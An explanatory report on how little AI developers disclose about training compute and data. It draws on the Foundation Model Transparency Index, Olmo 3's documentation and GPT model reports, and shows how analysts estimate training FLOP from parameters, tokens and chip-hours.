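# Missing public data on AI training compute and training data, and the limits of voluntary disclosure

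## What there is to know about how an AI model was made

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on text rather than writing its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. They feed it an enormous quantity of text and adjust the parameters slightly after every batch to improve its predictions. The model's capability depends on the design of the network, the amount of computation used in training, and the data.

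For most leading models, the public does not know how much computation or what data went into training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen large developers on what they disclose, and training data and training compute were among the subjects they were least open about. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "information asymmetries" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but policymakers and outside researchers mostly do not. They cannot find out by repeating the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

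The easiest way to see what information is missing about AI models is to look at one that is almost fully documented. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, released the Olmo 3 family in late 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of development. Most models that people call "open" are only open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters, but the data and training code may stay private. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is small compared with the leading commercial models, but it went through the same broad stages.

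### Collecting the data

The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, repetitive text and languages other than English removed about 85 percent of them, leaving 38.7 billion. Deleting exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Developers count text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and these documents contained about 8 trillion. The team then added academic PDFs, program code from GitHub, mathematical web pages, scientific preprints and Wikipedia, which brought the total to 9.31 trillion tokens.

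The team chose how much of each kind of data to take from the pool by training many tiny models on different blends and using their scores to predict which proportions would work best. It settled on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens: 76 percent web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs, 7 percent code and the rest nearly all mathematics and preprints. The mix repeats some of the data. The pool has 137 billion tokens of code and the mix has 409 billion, so an average piece of code appears about three times. The team stopped training the 32-billion-parameter model early, after 5.5 trillion tokens.

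"Dataset size" strictly means the number of distinct tokens, which can differ considerably from the number the model processed. A developer who announces a round figure in the trillions could mean the pool, the mix or the tokens processed. For Olmo 3, the largest of these is 1.7 times the smallest.

The modality and provenance of the data also belong to this stage. Modality is the kind of data. Olmo 3 learned from text, while many commercial models also learn from images, audio or video, and their developers could report how much of each they used. Provenance means where the data came from, how the developer acquired it and on what legal terms. For the PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues name their crawler and state that it obeyed robots.txt (the file in which a site's owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not access) and did not bypass paywalls.

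### Pretraining, and how to count it

Pretraining is the long first run over the bulk of the data, and for a model like this it takes most of the computation in the final run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run that produced a released model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI development, gives the usual shortcut for language models:

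training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. On the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer performs two operations: it multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. On the backward pass, it works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, because the computer has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the values that flowed into each layer. If the developers show the model the same token three times, it counts three times.

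For the larger Olmo 3 model:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above 10²⁵ FLOP, so training Olmo 3 took at most about a tenth as much.

The shortcut is fairly accurate but not exact. For the Swiss model in *Apertus* (2025), which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is 7 percent more. Part of the difference presumably comes from attention, the step in which the network compares tokens with one another, because the shortcut ignores operations that grow with the length of the text. Errors can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some sections of the network. For these models, the calculation should count only the parameters active for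 a given token. If a developer publishes only the total parameter count, outsiders cannot apply the shortcut with any confidence.

Anyone who knows two of the three quantities (compute, parameters and tokens) can calculate the third. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) therefore treats even a rough dataset size as a guide to compute. A developer who wants to keep compute secret also has some reason to withhold the token and parameter counts.

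Analysts can also estimate training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Olmo 3's pretraining ran for about 9.5 days on 512 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and then for 35 days on 1,024 of them. The calculation also requires utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent, and Ettinger and colleagues report 41 percent for this run. Since companies own many kinds of chip, analysts often convert a company's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their combined computing power.

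### Post-training and deployment

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text well but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant. The Olmo team then trained it in two more short stages, one with more mathematics, code and question-answering and one with long documents. Post-training followed in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked examples. In preference optimization, it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempted problems whose answers a computer could check, and the training strengthened whatever led to correct answers.

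Much of the data at these stages is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. A full account of its provenance would include which models wrote it and what the developer asked them to produce.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the arithmetic used for pretraining. One group of chips (the generator) writes attempts at problems, and another (the trainer) updates the parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured both for Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. The reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the trainer chips were idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for them. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the two groups used 95,900 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), about 9 percent of what pretraining used. But the trainer processed only 18.7 billion tokens, which by the rule of 6 took about a third of one percent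 of the pretraining FLOP. Writing an attempt needs only forward passes, at roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so generation would add little unless the generator wrote far more tokens than the trainer used. Whether reinforcement learning was a large or a negligible part of this model's training therefore depends on whether one counts hours or operations, and outsiders would need the developer to report both.

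In deployment, people use the model, usually inside a product with a chat window, filters and search. Developers can now report how many users the model has, how much text it handles, and how many chips and how much energy it takes to run. Training can also continue after release. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1, so anyone reporting a compute figure has to specify which version it covers.

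### Three kinds of compute

Training compute covers only the training run that produced the released model. Research compute covers the rest of the developer's work on the model, including experiments, failed runs and data generation. Deployment compute, which many writers call inference compute, is used to run the finished model for users. People quote each of the three as "the compute" of a model or a company, though the figures can differ severalfold.

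Morrison and colleagues have the clearest measurements of how compute is split between development and final runs. Across both sizes of Olmo 3 and all their variants, development took 6.85 million GPU-hours, or 82 percent of the total, and the final runs took 1.49 million.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
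| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% |

These totals leave out 4.9 million GPU-hours of data generation on a supercomputer with a different make of chip, which Morrison and colleagues count separately because the hours are not comparable. The effect on cost is just as large. Assuming $2 per chip per hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind the whole family would cost nearly $17 million.

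One nonprofit's practices might not match those of a commercial laboratory, but the little evidence from companies is consistent with them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses financial figures for three AI companies and puts the final runs' share at 10 to 23 percent, a range that includes Olmo 3's 18 percent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a second open project, allows a looser comparison. It records about 2 million GPU-hours in logged production runs, compared with 9 million allocated to the whole project, but the log omits post-training, so research does not account for the entire difference.

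A model's reported training compute also depends on whether earlier runs are counted. For Apertus 1.5, the developers continued pretraining existing models instead of starting from scratch, and the new runs used roughly a fifth of the energy of the original pretraining. Under Epoch AI's convention, the original run counts too, because the total includes any pretrained model used as a component. A company that reported only its latest run would give a much lower figure without stating anything false.

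Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024. The number of chips a company owns is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power it used for any one model.

### Who wants the numbers, and who collects them

Forecasters use information about how models were trained to project how fast AI will improve. Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and reasoned that the trend would hit an economic limit of about nine months per run around 2027. Regulators need the information because some laws apply only above a threshold, which can be an amount of FLOP or a number of users (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Authors, publishers and other rightsholders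 want to know whether a developer copied their work, but they are at a disadvantage in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists data and compute among seven advantages that AI companies hold over the parties requesting evidence. Safety researchers perhaps have the most direct use for the information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that knowing the training data helps evaluators infer what dangerous abilities a model may have acquired, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Evaluators also need to know whether the test questions were in the training set, since a model that has seen the answers will score too well.

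Three public efforts collect the available information on how AI models were made. Epoch AI's database had more than 3,000 models in September 2025, and lists training compute, parameter count and dataset size where staff could find or estimate them. They flag a model as "notable" for advancing the state of the art, heavy citation or use, historical importance, or high cost.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI companies disclose. Wan and colleagues define 100 yes-or-no indicators, each recording whether a company has published a given piece of information, and 34 of them concern how the model was made. There are separate indicators for the compute used in the final training run and for compute including research, as well as for the size of the data, its languages, and its public, licensed and synthetic sources.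 The average company scored about 40 out of 100 in 2025.

The Stanford AI Index is a broader annual survey, with statistics on research, investment and policy as well as models. Its count of notable models by country, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, uses the models Epoch AI identified, so the Index is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI. A model that Epoch AI's staff miss is likely to be missing from that count too.

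## Which facts developers publish and which they withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed public record of what individual companies disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues checked what thirteen companies had published about one flagship model each, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They used 34 disclosure indicators on how the company made the model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards.

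Of the 34, twelve cover how the company acquired its data and three cover how it processed them. Five cover the finished dataset's size, languages and subject areas, whether an outside party has access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild it. Nine cover compute. The last five cover the training stages and their objectives, the training code, the organization chart and the cost.

The team asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their own model. Seven agreed (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team then wrote the reports for six more companies (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from their websites, papers, code repositories and regulatory filings, and ran an AI agent over the same sources to catch what people had missed. Two team members independently scored every company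 on every indicator and agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores. The companies saw their scores before publication and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

Because a company can publish new facts in its report, its score depends partly on its willingness to take part. On 59 percent of the indicators about how a model was made, only companies that had written their own report earned a point. A company can also earn a point without disclosing the underlying fact. If it rents its computers and does not know how much energy they used, it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the supplier.

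### Data and compute in the 2025 Index

IBM scored highest with 95 points, followed by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. On average, companies met 9.2 of the 34 indicators about how they made their models and 17.8 of the 36 about use. Midjourney and Mistral met none of the 34, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each met at most three.

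Eight of the thirteen companies scored zero on all five indicators about the finished dataset: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The other five all gave the size of their data, but only IBM met all five indicators. Companies scored somewhat better on how they had acquired their data, averaging 31 percent. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported licensing deals by several other developers. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

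Nine companies named their compute provider, and most of them provided their own. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run, and only they gave a total that included research. DeepSeek disclosed the next most, giving the chips it used and how long the run took, which is enough for a rough estimate.

IBM and Writer were also the only companies to state what their models cost. IBM put its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer put its model at $7 million to $8 million. Leading models cost far more, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most. The two companies' full answers therefore reveal little about the largest training runs.

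### How far disclosure really fell

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, but the 2025 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from older indicators, wrote 55 new ones and made several requirements stricter. Before 2025, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for.

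The companies changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32. Fewer companies wrote their own reports. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the headline drop. Seven of the nine scored lower. The largest falls were at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14), while IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. Some of the remaining fall presumably comes from the harder indicators.

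Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 when asked essentially the same question. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and that the corpus held 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new model. It had listed 768 A100s (an earlier Nvidia chip) and 2,048 of Google's TPU chips for the older model, but gave only a total of about 1,500 processors of three kinds for the newer one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stated the number of chips in 2024 but only their type and the total GPU-hours in 2025.

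Changes to the indicators cannot explain these cases. The companies stopped publishing equivalent figures for newer models but did not retract the old figures. Wan and colleagues chose the cases as examples and did not count how many there were, so the cases show that some companies became less open but not how common this was.

A 2026 edition might settle the matter by repeating the new indicators, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In July 2026, Stanford CRFM's site still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest. Some citations are dated 2026 because the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper that year.

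### Successive releases of open models

A count does exist for models with downloadable weights. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies 24 of the 2025 indicators that bear on pretraining to 41 releases from 17 model families, with a cutoff in late August 2026. Every release is scored on the same 24 indicators, so a lower score for a later release cannot come from a harder test. Twenty-seven of the releases are open-weight, and the other fourteen are fully open, meaning that the developer also provides the training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors checked every decision against the documents.

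Releases met an average of 8.9 of the 24 indicators. Open-weight releases met between 1 and 10, and fully open ones between 14 and 18. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because providing access to code and data helps qualify a release as fully open and also raises its score.

Ten families had more than one release in the sample, giving 24 comparisons between consecutive releases. The score fell in eleven, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On individual indicators, Islam and Zaman found 38 losses and 28 gains. A loss means the later release's documentation no longer met a requirement the earlier release had met, and did not state that the earlier description still applied. Some losses may therefore reflect careless writing rather than secrecy. Older releases have also had more time to accumulate documentation, which would make the decline look somewhat steeper than it was.

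Some families still show a clear trend. Scores for the six DeepSeek releases in the sample fell from 6 for the first three to 5, 4 and then 3. For Meta's Llama models, the kind of information disclosed changed in ways the total score does not show. Meta named all seven data sources for Llama 1 and gave their shares: 67 percent Common Crawl, 15 percent C4 (a cleaned version of Common Crawl), and smaller amounts from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, arXiv and Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares again, but by broad category: 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta explained much more about how it had filtered the data, but it still did not say where the data came from.

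Dataset size was among the facts developers published most often, with 37 of the 41 releases meeting the requirement. The exceptions were Google's Gemma 3 and all three Mistral releases. Developers only had to state the amount of training data to one significant digit, broken down by modality. Only two releases gave an adequate breakdown by language and three others by subject area, all of them among the 37 that stated a size. For most open models, outsiders therefore know roughly how much data was used but have only a loose idea of what it contained.

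Developers disclosed final-run compute much less often. The indicator requires an amount of compute, normally in FLOP, and a description of how the developer measured or estimated it. Only two releases, OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) and Cerebras-GPT (from the chip maker Cerebras), met this requirement, though many other developers published something close. GPU-hours alone are not enough, because the same number of GPU-hours could correspond to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of 1.7 across the typical range of utilization. Some reports also left unclear which stages of training their totals covered.

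Islam and Zaman scored Llama 3.1 zero even though Meta gave a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the report did not explain how Meta had arrived at the number. Olmo 3 also scored zero, although anyone can estimate its compute from the published parameter and token counts. The count of two out of 41 is therefore a fair measure of how rarely developers state their compute in a form that others can check, but it greatly understates what outsiders can work out about open models.

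The sample probably overstates how much developers disclose, because it normally included only releases with a technical report. It also excluded every model whose weights are private.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's documentation of its GPT models is the best-known example of the same decline among closed models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gave GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters), the number of tokens it processed in training (300 billion) and its training compute (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP). Readers can check these figures against one another, since 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³.

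The GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues listed five sources of training data, with the size of each, its share of the training mix and how many times the model saw it. Filtered Common Crawl made up 60 percent of the mix, web pages that Reddit users had linked to 22 percent, two collections of books 8 percent each and Wikipedia 3 percent. The paper also reported how much the training data overlapped with the tests. But it identified the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2", and it gave the type of chip but not the number of chips or the length of the training run.

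In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. It described the training data only as publicly available material and material licensed from other companies. The report's graphs plotted performance against training compute, but OpenAI rescaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equalled 1. Readers could see what fraction of GPT-4's compute each smaller test model had used, but could not work out the absolute amount for any model.

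The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) named three broad sources of training data: the public internet, partnerships with third parties, and material that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated. It did not give the share from each source, the size of the dataset, the parameter count or any compute figure.

A 2024 study by Xu and Mustafaraj, cited by Islam and Zaman, found that OpenAI's documentation of the GPT models had become clearer about limitations and uses but more opaque about development. OpenAI's scores for o3 in the 2025 Index show a similar pattern. It scored zero on the finished dataset and on compute, but 60 percent on risks and 80 percent on measures to reduce them. The system cards of recent models can be very long and still leave out the basic facts that Brown and colleagues fitted into two tables.

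### Notable models and the models people use

Both the Index and the audit look closely at a few dozen models at most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers more, drawing on the models that Epoch AI classed as notable. Of 95 such models from 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and made the code open source for four. Closed models account for only part of this. Developers offered 45 of the 95 solely through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on the developer's computers. At least 35 of the models without training code must therefore have been released in some other way. Many of the models not limited to an API had downloadable weights.

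Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld the parameter count, dataset size and training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. Leading models with published figures were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, some for more than 100 days. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, probably because some developers no longer report theirs rather than because models have stopped growing.

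Developers of prominent open models also withhold training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about its data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires of open-source AI. By contrast, all fourteen fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's sample met an indicator based on the Initiative's definition. The results differ because Islam and Zaman deliberately included research projects such as Pythia and OLMo, which publish nearly everything but have far fewer users than Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek.

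*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) weighted environmental disclosure by how much each model was used, so that an obscure research model would not count as much as one with millions of users. It sorted models into three groups. Direct disclosure meant that the developer had reported energy use or emissions. Indirect disclosure meant that the developer had published training compute data or released the model weights, which let others estimate the environmental impact. The third group had neither.

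OpenRouter is a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Of its twenty most used models in May 2025, one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct disclosure and three had indirect disclosure. Models with no disclosure handled 84 percent of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14 percent and those with direct disclosure 2 percent.

The 84 percent figure is conservative for training compute because the test for indirect disclosure was lenient. A model passed if its developer had published either its weights or usable compute data. The sample also covers only OpenRouter traffic, which excludes conversations in ChatGPT and other companies' own apps. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people building software, who can easily switch to a cheap open-weight model. Across all use, the share going to undocumented models was probably higher.

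Luccioni and colleagues also examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. Direct environmental disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers reported energy use or emissions for 10 percent of that year's models, and then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, developers disclosed no environmental information for most new notable models. The decline began at about the time ChatGPT appeared, as leading models became commercial products.

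### Disclosure by type of release

The table below combines the two audits. The figures for closed models count the eight companies in the 2025 Index whose flagship model had private weights: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. The figures for open-weight and fully open models count releases in Islam and Zaman's sample. The columns are only roughly comparable because the Index covers all stages of training and the later audit only pretraining.

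Nearly every disclosure in the closed column comes from Writer. Without it, the only entry above zero would be the compute provider, which Amazon, Google and xAI also named. Writer met two of the five indicators about the finished dataset. One was size, and the rows marked "at most 1" are those that could be the other. Neither audit scores modality separately, because the requirement for dataset size includes a breakdown by modality. For parameters, the Index requires developers to disclose the model's size along with other basic properties, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can count the parameters.

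| Attribute | Closed (8 companies) | Open-weight (27 releases) | Fully open (14 releases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 | all, from the weights | all, from the weights |
| Dataset size, by modality | 1 | 23 | 14 |
| Shares of each language | at most 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each subject area | at most 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Data sources, in enough detail to rebuild the dataset | at most 1 | 0 | 14 |
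| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute provider | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Type and number of chips | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Duration, in both elapsed time and chip-hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute of the final run, with method | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Compute including research | 1 | not assessed | not assessed |
| Training code | 0 | 0 | 14 |

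## Estimating training compute from hardware and model size

Few developers state their training compute in a form that others can check, but many publish the numbers needed to work it out. For some closed models, those numbers have leaked. Epoch AI uses these numbers to estimate compute, either by counting operations or by working from chip time. When neither method is possible, it sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores.

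Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilization. It can rarely do this for the most secretive developers, which publish neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens. Information about their hardware is easier to find because a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide.

### Counting operations

The shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens condenses a longer calculation, in which an analyst goes through the network layer by layer and adds up the arithmetic for one forward pass. Epoch AI does this for the first transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design underlies today's language models. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the backward pass took twice as much again. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each:

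3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The model had 213 million parameters, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 37 percent higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from the tables that convert words into numbers, which hold about 62 million of the parameters but require no arithmetic to look up an entry. Such tables are a tiny fraction of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the error mostly disappears.

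DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. An analyst who used the total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18 and place it well above GPT-4.

Even with the right parameter count, the shortcut can be off by 10 or 20 percent. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the training operations per token for four models, assuming passages of 4,096 tokens. The shortcut gives a result 19 percent below the paper's figure for DeepSeek-V2, 11 percent below for DeepSeek-V3, almost the same for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 10 percent above for Alibaba's Qwen 72B. These errors are small compared with the others in this field.

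### Counting chip time

The hardware method needs four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image generator ImageGPT, had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 (an older Nvidia chip) running for 2,500 days. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI assumed the chips averaged 30 percent of that speed, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

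A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. When a developer does not state the format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on any chip with special circuits for it. A wrong guess can be the largest source of error in the calculation. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the format, so Epoch AI considers the compute uncertain by a factor of four. Manufacturers' data sheets can also cause errors, because some list a speed that applies only when the chip can skip many of the multiplications. On recent Nvidia chips, this speed is double the ordinary one, but developers do not normally train language models this way.

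Utilization falls short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because developers cannot divide the work perfectly evenly. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists rates for large language models ranging from 25 percent for GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. Developers seldom report utilization, and Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 of 63 frontier models released since 2018.

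Utilization rates sometimes fall outside the usual 30 to 50 percent. *Thomson* (2026) calculates compute separately for each training stage of two models, using measured utilization where possible. The larger model's total was 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times the estimate from assuming 30 percent throughout. Most of the increase came from a stage of continued pretraining on long passages, where measured utilization was 85 percent. According to Epoch AI's older guide, even 75 percent is very unlikely on a single chip, so the measurement may include time when the chips were busy but not doing useful arithmetic.

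An analyst can sometimes estimate the number of chips in a data center from its electricity supply. Epoch AI multiplies an H100's maximum draw of 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. For xAI's cluster in Memphis, Epoch AI used multipliers of 2.03 and 1.2, which gives 1.7 kilowatts. A 150-megawatt building would hold about 109,000 chips with the first multipliers and 88,000 with the second.

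### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 to allow a comparison of the two methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Counting operations gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware method starts from the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that speed, 2.664 million chip-hours could have produced at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two methods agree if utilization was about 35 percent, which is well within the normal range. The hardware method alone, assuming utilization of 30 to 50 percent, would have given an estimate of 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

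Zhao and colleagues later published the utilization that DeepSeek had measured, which was 39 or 44 percent depending on how attention is counted. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so about half the comparisons between tokens in a passage are unnecessary. The 39 percent figure excludes these comparisons and gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the 44 percent figure includes them and gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three reasonable conventions therefore give totals that differ by about a quarter for one of the best-documented large models.

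The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers normally calculate utilization by multiplying the operations per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and utilization therefore just recovers the original operation count. Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours and tokens are consistent, and they are. At the 272.8 billion tokens a day that Zhao and colleagues report for 2,048 chips, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.667 million chip-hours. But all of these figures come from DeepSeek. If it had understated its chip-hours tenfold, the true utilization would have been an implausible 3.5 percent. A twofold understatement would imply 17 percent, which is poor but possible, so outsiders could not have detected it from this comparison.

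DeepSeek-V3 also shows how number formats can distort hardware-based estimates. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An analyst who took the 8-bit peak speed and assumed the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization would have got 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the count from parameters and tokens. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so two runs with equal FLOP may have needed very different amounts of hardware.

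Counting works well for open models because the inputs are public. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the shortcut to a range of small open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Alibaba trained this 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many total parameters.

### Closed models

For a closed model, the inputs are usually a rough number of chips and a rough period. Take a run on 100,000 H100s that lasted somewhere between 60 and 120 days. The low end, at 30 percent utilization, is:

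100,000 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The high estimate, which assumes 120 days of training at 50 percent utilization, is about 5 × 10²⁶. This is a little over three times the low estimate, and uncertainty about duration contributes slightly more to the gap than uncertainty about utilization.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, is a real example. Musk said that pretraining used 100,000 H100s and ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware. R&D World cited a reported figure of 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on that many chips. At normal utilization, this is 2.1 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3 × 10²⁶, in the middle of that range. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would require 65 percent utilization over those hours. xAI may have used some 8-bit arithmetic, or more chip-hours than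 the press reported. The estimates are within a factor of about two of each other.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. It describes the xAI statements behind this figure as "often vague". Its published total is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some observers suggest that the run reached 10²⁷ FLOP, while others put it closer to 10²⁶.

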